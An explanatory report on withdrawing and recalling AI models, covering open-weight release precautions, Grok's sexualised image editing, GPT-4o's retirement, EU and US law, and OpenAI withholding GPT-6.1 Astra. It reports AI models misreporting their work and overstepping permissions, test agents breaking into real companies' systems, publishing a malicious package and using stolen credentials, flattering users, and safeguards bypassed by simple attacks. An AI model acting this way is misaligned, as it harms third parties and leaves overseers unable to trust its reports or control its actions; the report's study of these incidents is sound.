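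People who want what the developer tried to withdraw have every reason to keep the old weights, even after everyone else moves on. When Microsoft deleted WizardLM-2, interest in it surged, partly because Reddit users assumed that it must be toxic, according to OctoAI. In July 2026 the page for alpindale's copy, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, still showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month, although newer models had long since overtaken it. If a flaw makes an open model useful to criminals, the most dangerous use could continue even if overall use falls steeply.

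## Substitutes for recall in open-weight releases

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to do most of its correcting before release. It can host the model for a while to see what goes wrong, test what an attacker might turn it into, or keep it from learning the most dangerous material. After publication, it depends on other people to make repairs and adopt them.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because its developer can no longer block requests or ban users once the weights are released. The framework is a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI.

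### Hosting first and publishing later

In a staged release, the developer offers the model on its own servers and publishes the weights later. If a serious flaw turns up in between, the developer can still roll the model back or cancel publication.

Developers now wait less time before publishing a model's weights, if they wait at all. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 for 264 days after announcing it. The Chinese company Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days in July 2026 before publishing its weights, and Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had no waiting period.

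Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. It presented the model on 14 August 2026 but withheld the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding software vulnerabilities than planned and needed more protection first. Selected security partners tested it in controlled settings before Z.AI widened access. Z.AI released the weights on 28 August, later than it had first announced (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

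Two weeks of hosting would probably catch a flaw like GPT-4o's flattery, which drew public complaints within about a day. At a million uses a day, a fault in one answer out of 100,000 would occur 140 times over the two weeks. But someone still has to recognise the fault, and ChatGPT's milder habit of agreeing with people who were losing touch with reality lasted for months before the default model improved.

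A developer learns much less about deliberate misuse from the hosted period. Someone planning an attack has good reason to wait for the weights, since nobody can monitor a private copy. Ordinary hosting also doesn't show how the model will behave after people modify it, although a developer can learn something about this by letting customers fine-tune the hosted version. Any repair also has to be made in the weights, because people who download the model can run it without a filter or system prompt the developer added to deal with a flaw.

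GLM-5.3 shows that a short delay may achieve little. A month after its weights came out, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards in most of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing models and reported that its own safeguards withstood the same attacks. But if they are right, Z.AI can now strengthen the safeguards only in its hosted version and future releases.

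A staged release can also give defenders a head start, for instance by letting them find and repair holes in their software before attackers have the same model. Commey points out that this works only if the defenders finish before the weights come out and before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. If both the defenders' work and the attackers' search end at random times with constant rates, the chance of success is

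μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the defenders' rate, λ the attackers' rate and τ the length of the wait in years. Commey's baseline for λ is 0.95, which means that attackers need a little over a year on average. Suppose defenders need six months on average, so that μ is 2. An 11-day wait then gives them about a 6% chance of finishing in time, and a wait of 264 days gives them about 60%. These rates are illustrative, but a wait of days is clearly too short for work that takes months.

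Developers could keep some ability to recall a model by releasing only part of it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes "split deployment", in which users hold part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on a server. Every answer needs both parts, so the developer can withdraw the model by switching off the server. But exchanging data between the two parts makes the model slower, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing part. Users would also lose much of what they want from open weights, including the ability to run the model offline.

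### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI had planned a July 2025 release for its first open-weight model in years. On 11 July, Altman postponed it without giving a new date, to allow more safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas". "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, in a post reproduced by Gizmodo (2025). People speculated online that the cause was a technical fault or the strength of Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released the same day, but OpenAI confirmed neither.

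The release came 25 days later, on 5 August, in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI published the weights without a hosted period first and relied on testing instead. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model in its ordinary form stayed below the company's "High" risk level for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

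OpenAI also tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars. They trained private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then compared them with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had already rated below the High level.

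The biology copy beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology tests, by a single point. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it performed about as well as o3. The cybersecurity copy could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker might do better with more varied training data or better supporting software.

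OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent. For example, it added a test of whether the model could find errors in laboratory procedures. It declined to repeat every test with software that picks the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain.

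OpenAI's decision also rested on what other companies had released. The Chinese models Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would add little to the dangerous biological abilities already available in open models. This comparison is sensible for a single release, but if every developer needs only to stay close to the last model, a series of small steps can lead to a very dangerous model, as Wallace and colleagues themselves warn.

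In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides OpenAI's whose developer had reported such tests before release. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when to publish weights, so one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous. Even if a careful developer withholds a dangerous model, a competitor may release one with the same ability once it catches up.

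### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

OpenAI's tests estimated how much dangerous knowledge an attacker could get out of a finished model. A developer can also try to keep that knowledge out by filtering the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach in biology. (Kyle O'Brien, the lead researcher, is not the O'Brien who wrote about deployment corrections.)

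Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the others, a program first searched each document for words associated with dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two such words, about 8% of the main dataset. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents intended for the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

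The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and much worse on questions related to biological threats. In one test format, they did no better than chance. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights). The models still resisted acquiring the knowledge, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

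Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid a protection added after training. This matters for open-weight models because most people who fine-tune them are not attackers. A law firm that fine-tunes a filtered model on its contracts is unlikely to make it dangerous by accident.

The method has several limits:

- **The resistance is finite.** O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not very much in absolute terms. They hope that suitable training text will be hard to get, since the collection they used, with its accompanying tests, cost other researchers over $200,000 to make.
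- **A filtered model can still read.** When the researchers put the relevant passage in front of it, it could answer questions about dangerous biology. A second protection reduced this, but no combination they tried withstood every attack.
- **The models were small.** They were weaker than other open models of their size, and the tests used multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for real danger.
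- **Filtering seems to work for knowledge but not for manners.** Studies that filtered out toxic text did not reliably get models that resisted producing it.

The last point rules out many of the flaws that developers have had to correct quickly. GPT-4o's flattery, for example, did not depend on a rare set of documents, and no filter could have removed every example of people telling each other what they want to hear.

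The details of the filter also matter. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused a filter from GPT-4o and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the model scored about the same on biology tests as OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved. Half of a very large collection may still be enough to learn from. Casper and colleagues take this result as a sign that filtering can fail if done the wrong way.

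*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites early experiments in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more as language models grew, although larger models might be expected to learn more from the few documents a filter misses. The largest model in those experiments had 1.8 billion weights, far fewer than the 117 billion in gpt-oss-120b.

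Filters can also remove too much. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) addresses this by removing individual tokens, since unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents. The problem is harder in cybersecurity, where defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. A developer may not discover a bad filter until training is finished, and may then have to train the whole model again.

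### Training a model to resist tampering

Retraining from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to protect existing models. Some methods try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Others simulate later attempts to change the model and adjust its weights so that those attempts make little progress. If these methods worked, a developer could publish a model and expect its safety training to survive such changes.

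Defences against hostile fine-tuning have so far worked mostly in their inventors' own tests. Casper and colleagues found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while tests by other teams usually put the limit at several hundred steps. Methods that resisted for longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tested five defences and concluded that the approach was still brittle.

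Comparing the methods is difficult because each team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. *TamperBench* (2026) is an attempt at a common test, covering 21 open-weight models and nine kinds of tampering. Better tests matter because a developer that overrates its protection will discover the mistake only after publishing the weights.

The table compares what the main precautions could do about four kinds of flaw. The ratings are rough judgements from the evidence above.

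| Flaw | Hosted period | Tests on a modified copy | Filtered training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, as in GPT-4o | Likely to reveal it within days | Little help | Little help |
| False allegations, as in Gemma | May reveal them, if someone asks about the right person | Little help | Little help, since the model invents them |
| Dangerous biological knowledge | Reveals only what people ask for while the host can watch | Can estimate the worst case | Can prevent much of it |
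| Safety training that later fine-tuning wears away | Reveals it only if customers can fine-tune | Can measure it | Helps only where the danger lies in missing knowledge |

The precautions therefore complement each other. A developer that filtered its biology data but skipped the hosted period could still publish a model that flatters vulnerable people. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* ranks data filtering and audits with full access to the weights among the most important measures, but says that no current method gives a hard guarantee.

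### Repairs without the developer

Supporters of open weights can answer that recall is only one way to correct a model, and that it depends entirely on the developer. Customers of OpenAI's API have to leave GPT-4o in January 2027 whether or not the replacement suits them. A company with its own copy of an open-weight model can test a new version for a year before switching, or keep a version that works for as long as it likes.

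Outsiders can also study an open model's internal workings, check the developer's claims and try out repairs in ways that a hosted model does not allow. OctoAI could arrange the missing toxicity test of WizardLM-2 only because it still had a copy.

DeepSeek-R1 avoided subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government or repeated the official Chinese line on them. In February 2025, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, released R1-1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions about these subjects. Perplexity did not need DeepSeek's permission or help, and other people could download the retrained model.

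R1-1776 was a separate set of weights under a new name. It did not change DeepSeek's own app, the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded, or the models others had built from R1.

People also disagree about what counts as a repair. Wallace and colleagues mention Perplexity's R1-1776 as one of many "uncensored" versions of open models, in a passage about how people disable a model's refusals. Perplexity regarded DeepSeek's restrictions as a flaw, but someone else may see a refusal to help with a weapon as a flaw too. Both can change a model whose weights are open, and no central authority decides which change is a correction.

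Most users of the largest open models will also depend on a few companies to repair them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI processors for running Kimi K3, according to Commey, and retraining a model usually takes more computing power than running it. If several companies can make repairs, an open model may still get its first repair sooner than a closed model whose developer is slow or unwilling to fix it, but flawed copies of the open model will almost certainly stay in use longer.

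An incident in July 2026 shows why an organisation might want its own copy of a model even if hosted models are better. After AI agents from an OpenAI security test broke into Hugging Face, its staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attackers. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the work with GLM 5.2, an earlier Z.AI model, on its own servers, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company.

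The hosted filters worked roughly as their developers intended, and an attacker could have sent similar material. But Hugging Face could not wait for a provider to review a false alarm during a break-in. It later recommended that hosted models keep their safeguards and that defenders have a tested model of their own in reserve. Commey cautions that this was one case, with no comparison with the same work under other conditions.

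### What central control costs

The developer of a hosted model can correct it for everyone within hours, a large advantage if the developer is competent and the correction is right. But the same control allows one decision to cut off every user, as happened with Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government ordered its developer to switch it off. That month, a US national security memorandum told agencies to prevent suppliers from unilaterally disabling or substantially changing the government's critical systems.

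A hospital or a power company might reasonably want similar protection. Open weights provide it but make the organization responsible for its own updates. A contract for a hosted model could instead require notice and a fallback, but an emergency withdrawal may override the notice requirement, and the fallback has to be good enough for the work.

Central control also delays small defenders more than well-funded attackers. The attackers may steal a withheld model, copy its abilities by training on its answers, or use a foreign equivalent, which small organisations defending themselves often can't do. In Commey's baseline, attackers have a 61% chance of getting a substitute within a year and defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the weights would raise both to 100%, so it would increase defenders' access more than attackers'.

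This does not show that publishing a model is safer, because publishing also gives it to people who could not have stolen or built one, and some of them will misuse it. Defenders benefit only if they use their access to put protections in place, such as by installing a software patch. Commey compared controlled access, a head start for defenders, and open release with and without safeguards under many combinations of assumptions, and found that each option came out best under some of them. Nobody has yet measured most of the quantities needed to determine which is best for a real model.

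If someone steals the weights of a hosted model, the developer cannot recall them, just as it could not recall published weights. The thief may keep the copy secret, which limits how many people can misuse it but also prevents outsiders from examining it or preparing defences. Publication gives the model to everyone at once, including many people who could never have stolen it.

Theft may also be worse than publication in one respect. A developer that intends to publish a model can filter the training data and test for the worst case first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A company that expects to keep its model behind classifiers has less reason to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights, and a thief gets the weights without the classifiers. Filtering a hosted model's training data could therefore limit the harm from theft. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the host could still give trusted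 users the missing knowledge by connecting the model to a separate database.

A model still needs security after it leaves service. Because Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models, it has to protect them all from theft for as long as the company exists, including any it withdrew because they were dangerous.

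## Who decides on a withdrawal and what delays it

In January 2026 xAI could have corrected Grok quickly, because the model ran on servers the company controlled. In July 2025 it had switched off the bot's replies on X within hours of noticing the "MechaHitler" posts. It could have switched off image editing just as fast and left the rest of Grok running, but it restricted the feature in steps over about two weeks, while Grok continued to make sexualised pictures of real people.

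### Grok's image editing

X users could tag Grok under someone else's photo and ask it to show the person in a bikini or less, and Grok would post the result in the thread. Complaints spread in the last days of December 2025. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of a sample of 20,000 images Grok made between 25 December and 1 January showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. The Decoder reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh estimated Grok was producing about 6,700 sexually suggestive or revealing images an hour. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

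The British dates below come from Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, and a list kept by Digital Policy Alert (2026). Brussels Signal's *EC opens formal investigation into Musk’s Grok after sexualised pics go viral* (2026) mentions the order to keep records.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom | Contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain what it is doing |
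| Early January | European Commission | Orders X to keep its records on Grok until at least the end of the year |
| 9 January | xAI | Limits image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opens a formal investigation of X |
| 14 January | xAI | Announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing, for all users |
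| 26 January | European Commission | Opens a formal investigation of X |
| 3 February | The UK's data protection regulator | Opens an investigation of X and xAI |
| 17 February | Ofcom | Announces tests of Grok from its own accounts |
| 14 October | Ofcom | Narrows its investigation, without a finding |

At Oh's rate, Grok would have made more than 600,000 such images in the four days between Ofcom's first contact and the first restriction.

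That restriction removed access for most users, and X had card details for the rest, which could in theory make abusers easier to identify (Fortune, 2026). Paying subscribers could still use Grok to undress women in photos (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *The Grok Nudify Controversy*, 2026). The second restriction covered subscribers too. xAI also promised to block such images in places where they are illegal (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images*, 2026).

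By 13 and 14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics. xAI announced its second restriction late on the 14th, so the subscriber limit or earlier, unannounced filter changes probably caused much of the fall. But Grok's own website and app could still produce full nudity and sexual acts, and on 19 January AI Forensics was still finding images of people who appeared to be minors. Reuters reporters also got sexualised images from Grok after telling it that the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

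xAI was slower than in July mainly because its owner did not agree that it had a serious fault. Few customers want a chatbot that praises Hitler, but xAI was promoting a "Spicy Mode" for its image generator. Musk called attempts to stop the pictures an "excuse for censorship".

The company had also done little of the preparation that O'Brien and colleagues recommend. Vergnolle relays a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok was heading for an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. X did not assess Grok in any of its three reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item".

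### Investigations that take longer than the fix

xAI announced its main restriction nine days after Ofcom's first contact. Nearly eleven months later, neither Ofcom nor the Commission had announced whether X had broken the law.

Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's reply before making a final decision. In February it said this typically takes months. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that it had not reached a provisional decision by mid-October. But it had found that some unverified accounts could see pornography on X, and X changed its systems as soon as Ofcom raised the matter. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make internet providers block a site, but says the legal bar for this is high.

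The law also left a gap for the standalone Grok service, which produced the worst images. Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images there. The Online Safety Act generally covers images that a chatbot makes without searching the web only if they are pornographic or users can share them with each other on the service. If they are pornographic, the service must check users' ages, but that doesn't protect the person pictured. From 6 February it became a crime in Britain to create or request intimate images of somebody without their consent, but that law is aimed at the user.

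The European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). It saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters, according to heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X*. A company may therefore be able to delay an order by making corrections, even if they leave much of the problem in place.

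Regulators also had to consider how the US government would react. Nolan (2026), in *U.K. investigation into X over allegedly illegal deepfakes*, warned of a dispute with the United States over free speech. Vergnolle describes heavy American pressure on European regulators to enforce their platform rules less.

Reuters' *Musk dealt blow over Grok deepfakes, but regulatory fight far from over* (2026) credited regulators with forcing Musk to back down. The timing fits, since the first restriction came on the day of Ofcom's deadline and the second came two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. Public anger also put pressure on Musk, so nobody can tell how much the regulators contributed. But a fine or a national ban was possible from the first week, whereas a formal decision will come far too late to have reduced the number of deepfakes.

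### Users who want the old model back

A developer can also come under pressure to keep a flawed model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it released GPT-5. It wanted to replace a confusing menu of models with a single system, and it presented GPT-5 as better at almost everything. It did not describe the removal as a safety measure, although it had partly rolled back GPT-4o's flattery in April.

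Many users were upset by GPT-4o's removal, some because they had come to treat it as a companion. Altman promised within about a day to restore it for paying users, and conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people cared about some of its qualities. By 12 August all paying users could select it again. Altman said OpenAI would give plenty of notice if it ever retired the model.

OpenAI gave 15 days' notice, announcing on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Its reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day and that newer models offered more of the warmth people had missed. Even at ChatGPT's April 2025 user count, 0.1% would have been about half a million people.

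The protests delayed GPT-4o's removal by six months. That may have been reasonable for users who simply preferred its style. The delay is more worrying if GPT-4o's readiness to agree with people is a safety flaw, because the users most attached to such a model may include those it harms most. The developer can then learn from their protests how popular the model is, but very little about whether it is safe. A company that has complaints from subscribers and only uncertain evidence of harm will find it easy to delay a withdrawal.

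### Who can order a withdrawal

Some governments can overrule a developer that delays withdrawing a model. The United States did so in June 2026, when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5. Most AI-specific laws work more slowly, and several do not yet fully apply.

| Law | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaks the rules | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 if the system is part of a product |
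| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model | 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, ban on "nudification" | Prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent | 2 December 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 1 January 2026 |
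| New York's RAISE Act | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules. The provider must also tell its distributors and business customers. In the Act, withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, and recalling it means getting back or disabling systems that customers already have. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. The Act defines high-risk systems by their use, and they include software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan, and AI that serves as a safety component in a machine.

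These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Leaseurope (2026) lists the new dates. If a company discovers that its hiring software rejects people unfairly, the AI Act does not yet oblige it to withdraw the software, though anti-discrimination laws may make it expensive to keep the software in use.

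The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU did not postpone this power. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the rules.

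Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may make three kinds of request to a provider. It may ask the provider to comply with its ordinary duties. It may ask for measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm in the EU. It may also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the only condition is that this be "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

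A dialogue followed by a request could take weeks, and a fine could take longer. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes a draft that would let the Commission act sooner when there is an urgent risk of serious damage, by ordering interim measures based on preliminary evidence. These measures could include keeping a model off the market. Such an order would be the closest European equivalent of the one that stopped Fable 5.

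The EU wrote its ban on "nudification" partly in response to Grok. The ban covers systems built for nudification and systems sold "without reasonable safety measures" against it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). The AI Office enforces the AI Act's prohibitions when one company makes both the model and the system, or when the system is part of a very large platform. Grok on X meets the second condition and probably the first. If the events of January happened again, the Commission could ask directly whether Grok had reasonable safeguards, without having to show that X had assessed its risks badly. Vergnolle doubts that new bans are better than vigorously enforcing the rules Europe already had.

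The two American state laws are about information, and neither lets the state order a developer to withdraw a model. Their main sanction is a fine, and in California the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. California's law also defines incidents narrowly, to include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Grok's pictures and GPT-4o's flattery would not have qualified as incidents.

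The reporting deadlines are also long compared with the time a host needs to withdraw or patch a model. OpenAI finished rolling back GPT-4o about four days after the first complaints, so a report filed at the 15-day deadline would have described a completed fix. Reports can still help the state warn other developers whose models might have the same fault, and a 24-hour deadline may be short enough for the state to put pressure on a hesitant developer.

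A state can also fall back on older laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January 2026 and two days later sent a letter demanding that it stop producing the images. Such a letter is not itself binding, but it warns the company that the state may ask a court for a binding order.

### What an order can do about open weights

Article 93 makes no exception for open-weight models. The AI Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Commission could therefore ask an American or Chinese developer to withdraw an open-weight model, but the developer could only stop distributing it. A foreign developer with no business in Europe might not even do that, because the Commission would have trouble collecting a fine.

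California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Its definition of a full shutdown covered only the models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so it excluded copies on other people's computers.

A government order to withdraw a model would have the most effect on companies that run or distribute it. Cloud hosts, large websites such as Hugging Face, and most businesses that put a model into a product have offices and bank accounts, so they would probably comply even if the developer had ignored the same government. An order can also require the developer to warn its users and publish a corrected version.

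The open-weight example earlier had a million uses a day, halving every six months, which gave a remaining exposure of 263 million uses. Suppose that 70% of this use goes through companies that obey an order within 30 days, and that everyone else carries on as before. The exposure becomes roughly

0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 263 ≈ 100 million uses.

The shares are hypothetical, but such an order could plausibly prevent more than half of the remaining use. It would be more useful against a fault that does harm through ordinary products, like Gemma's invented allegations, than against an ability that a few criminals want.

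### A model that OpenAI did not release

A developer avoids all these difficulties if it finds the flaw before anyone outside has the model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

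Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety*, relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, which interviewed Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The two faults are worse together, because a user who gets a false account of the work may not discover that the model overstepped.

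The new model had also improved. It was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected it to be much better at working without human help. Jain described a trade-off between staying within a task's limits and persisting through obstacles. Training that rewards persistence may well have made the model less likely to stop and ask. Progress on this kind of fault is evidently uneven, since OpenAI had reported that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, was significantly less likely to carry out unauthorised transactions or destroy data.

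If nobody outside the company has a model, its remaining exposure is zero, so OpenAI did not have to persuade resellers, wait for customers with pinned versions or trace fine-tunes. The decision was also easier because customers still had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, and they had never used the new model, so they could not miss it the way people had missed GPT-4o. OpenAI still gave up the sales and publicity of a launch, and competitors gained time to catch up.

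The price in knowledge is harder to see. Suppose that a model misreports its work in one task out of 10,000. A test with 1,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of catching this even once:

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 10%.

At a million tasks a day, the same fault would occur about 100 times daily, and some users would notice. Real use also brings situations that no tester thought of. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, points out that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of each agent alone do not predict.

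Because OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it will not learn how often the two faults would have hurt anyone, or whether customers' own safeguards would have caught them. Withholding the model may also make it harder to tell whether a repair has worked. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem may leave the cause in place, and asked for evidence that an improvement holds beyond those tests.

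OpenAI could have collected some of that evidence by giving the model to a small group of customers who had agreed to close monitoring, much as Anthropic first did with Mythos 5. This kind of release suits a fault that causes small, reversible damage. But an agent that oversteps its permissions in customers' real accounts might delete files or send money that nobody can get back, even in a small trial.

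Withholding a model protects people only if the developer also keeps it away from real systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did so during a test. Withholding also works only for flaws the developer can measure. OpenAI had no launch test for GPT-4o's flattery, but in September 2026 it had tests for honesty and for staying within permission, and it acted on the results.

No law required OpenAI to stop. Barez welcomed its decision but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Baronchelli noted that the published information does not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Without the scores or the threshold, outsiders cannot judge how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short or how narrowly OpenAI's released models passed.

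## Harms that remain after a model is withdrawn

OpenAI had no damage to repair after it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, because no customer had used the model. Withdrawing a model that people already use stops new answers and actions but doesn't undo the effects of earlier ones. By then the model may have changed someone's computer system or beliefs. Code it wrote may be running in a business, and its text may be in another model's training data. The developer can't repair most of this alone, and the people who could repair it often don't know anything is wrong.

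### Actions in other people's systems

Claude Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database during a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave it a live connection. The model found a document with instructions for the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that did not exist. It decided to publish malicious code under that name on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and wait for the target to install it.

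The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. In its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic says it believes all 15 belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its login credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that company's live database.

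Accounts differ on who stopped the package. Anthropic credits PyPI's security systems with removing it automatically. Hakan (2026), in *Edition 14*, identifies the package as mlflow-ui and links to his article in the newspaper Der Standard, which credits a man from Vienna. Both may be right. PyPI (2026) explained after another attack that reports from trusted people can trigger an automatic quarantine.

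Removing the package did not cancel the stolen credentials. The security company has to cancel them itself, then search its logs for what the intruder read and check that the intruder left nothing behind. It can start only once it knows about the break-in. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in July, Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, and the first two that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

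Anthropic has not published the date of the upload, but it says it regularly runs such tests before release. This suggests that the package went online before 9 June, more than six weeks before Anthropic discovered the incident. If so, the government-ordered suspension of Mythos 5 on 12 June fell within that period. Suspending the model for every customer did not make the company with the leaked credentials any safer.

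| Model | What it did | When | When Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into third parties' systems | January 2026 | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied a real company's user data and deleted records | April or later | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published the package and entered a security company's database | April or later | 24 July |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's application | April or later | 24 July |
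| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Sent police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 28 September |

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the same day it began reviewing its records and saw signs of trouble. It identified three of the incidents the next day and wrote to the affected organisations on 27 July. On 30 July, a week after the tests stopped, it was still trying to reach one of the organisations, and the repairs had barely begun.

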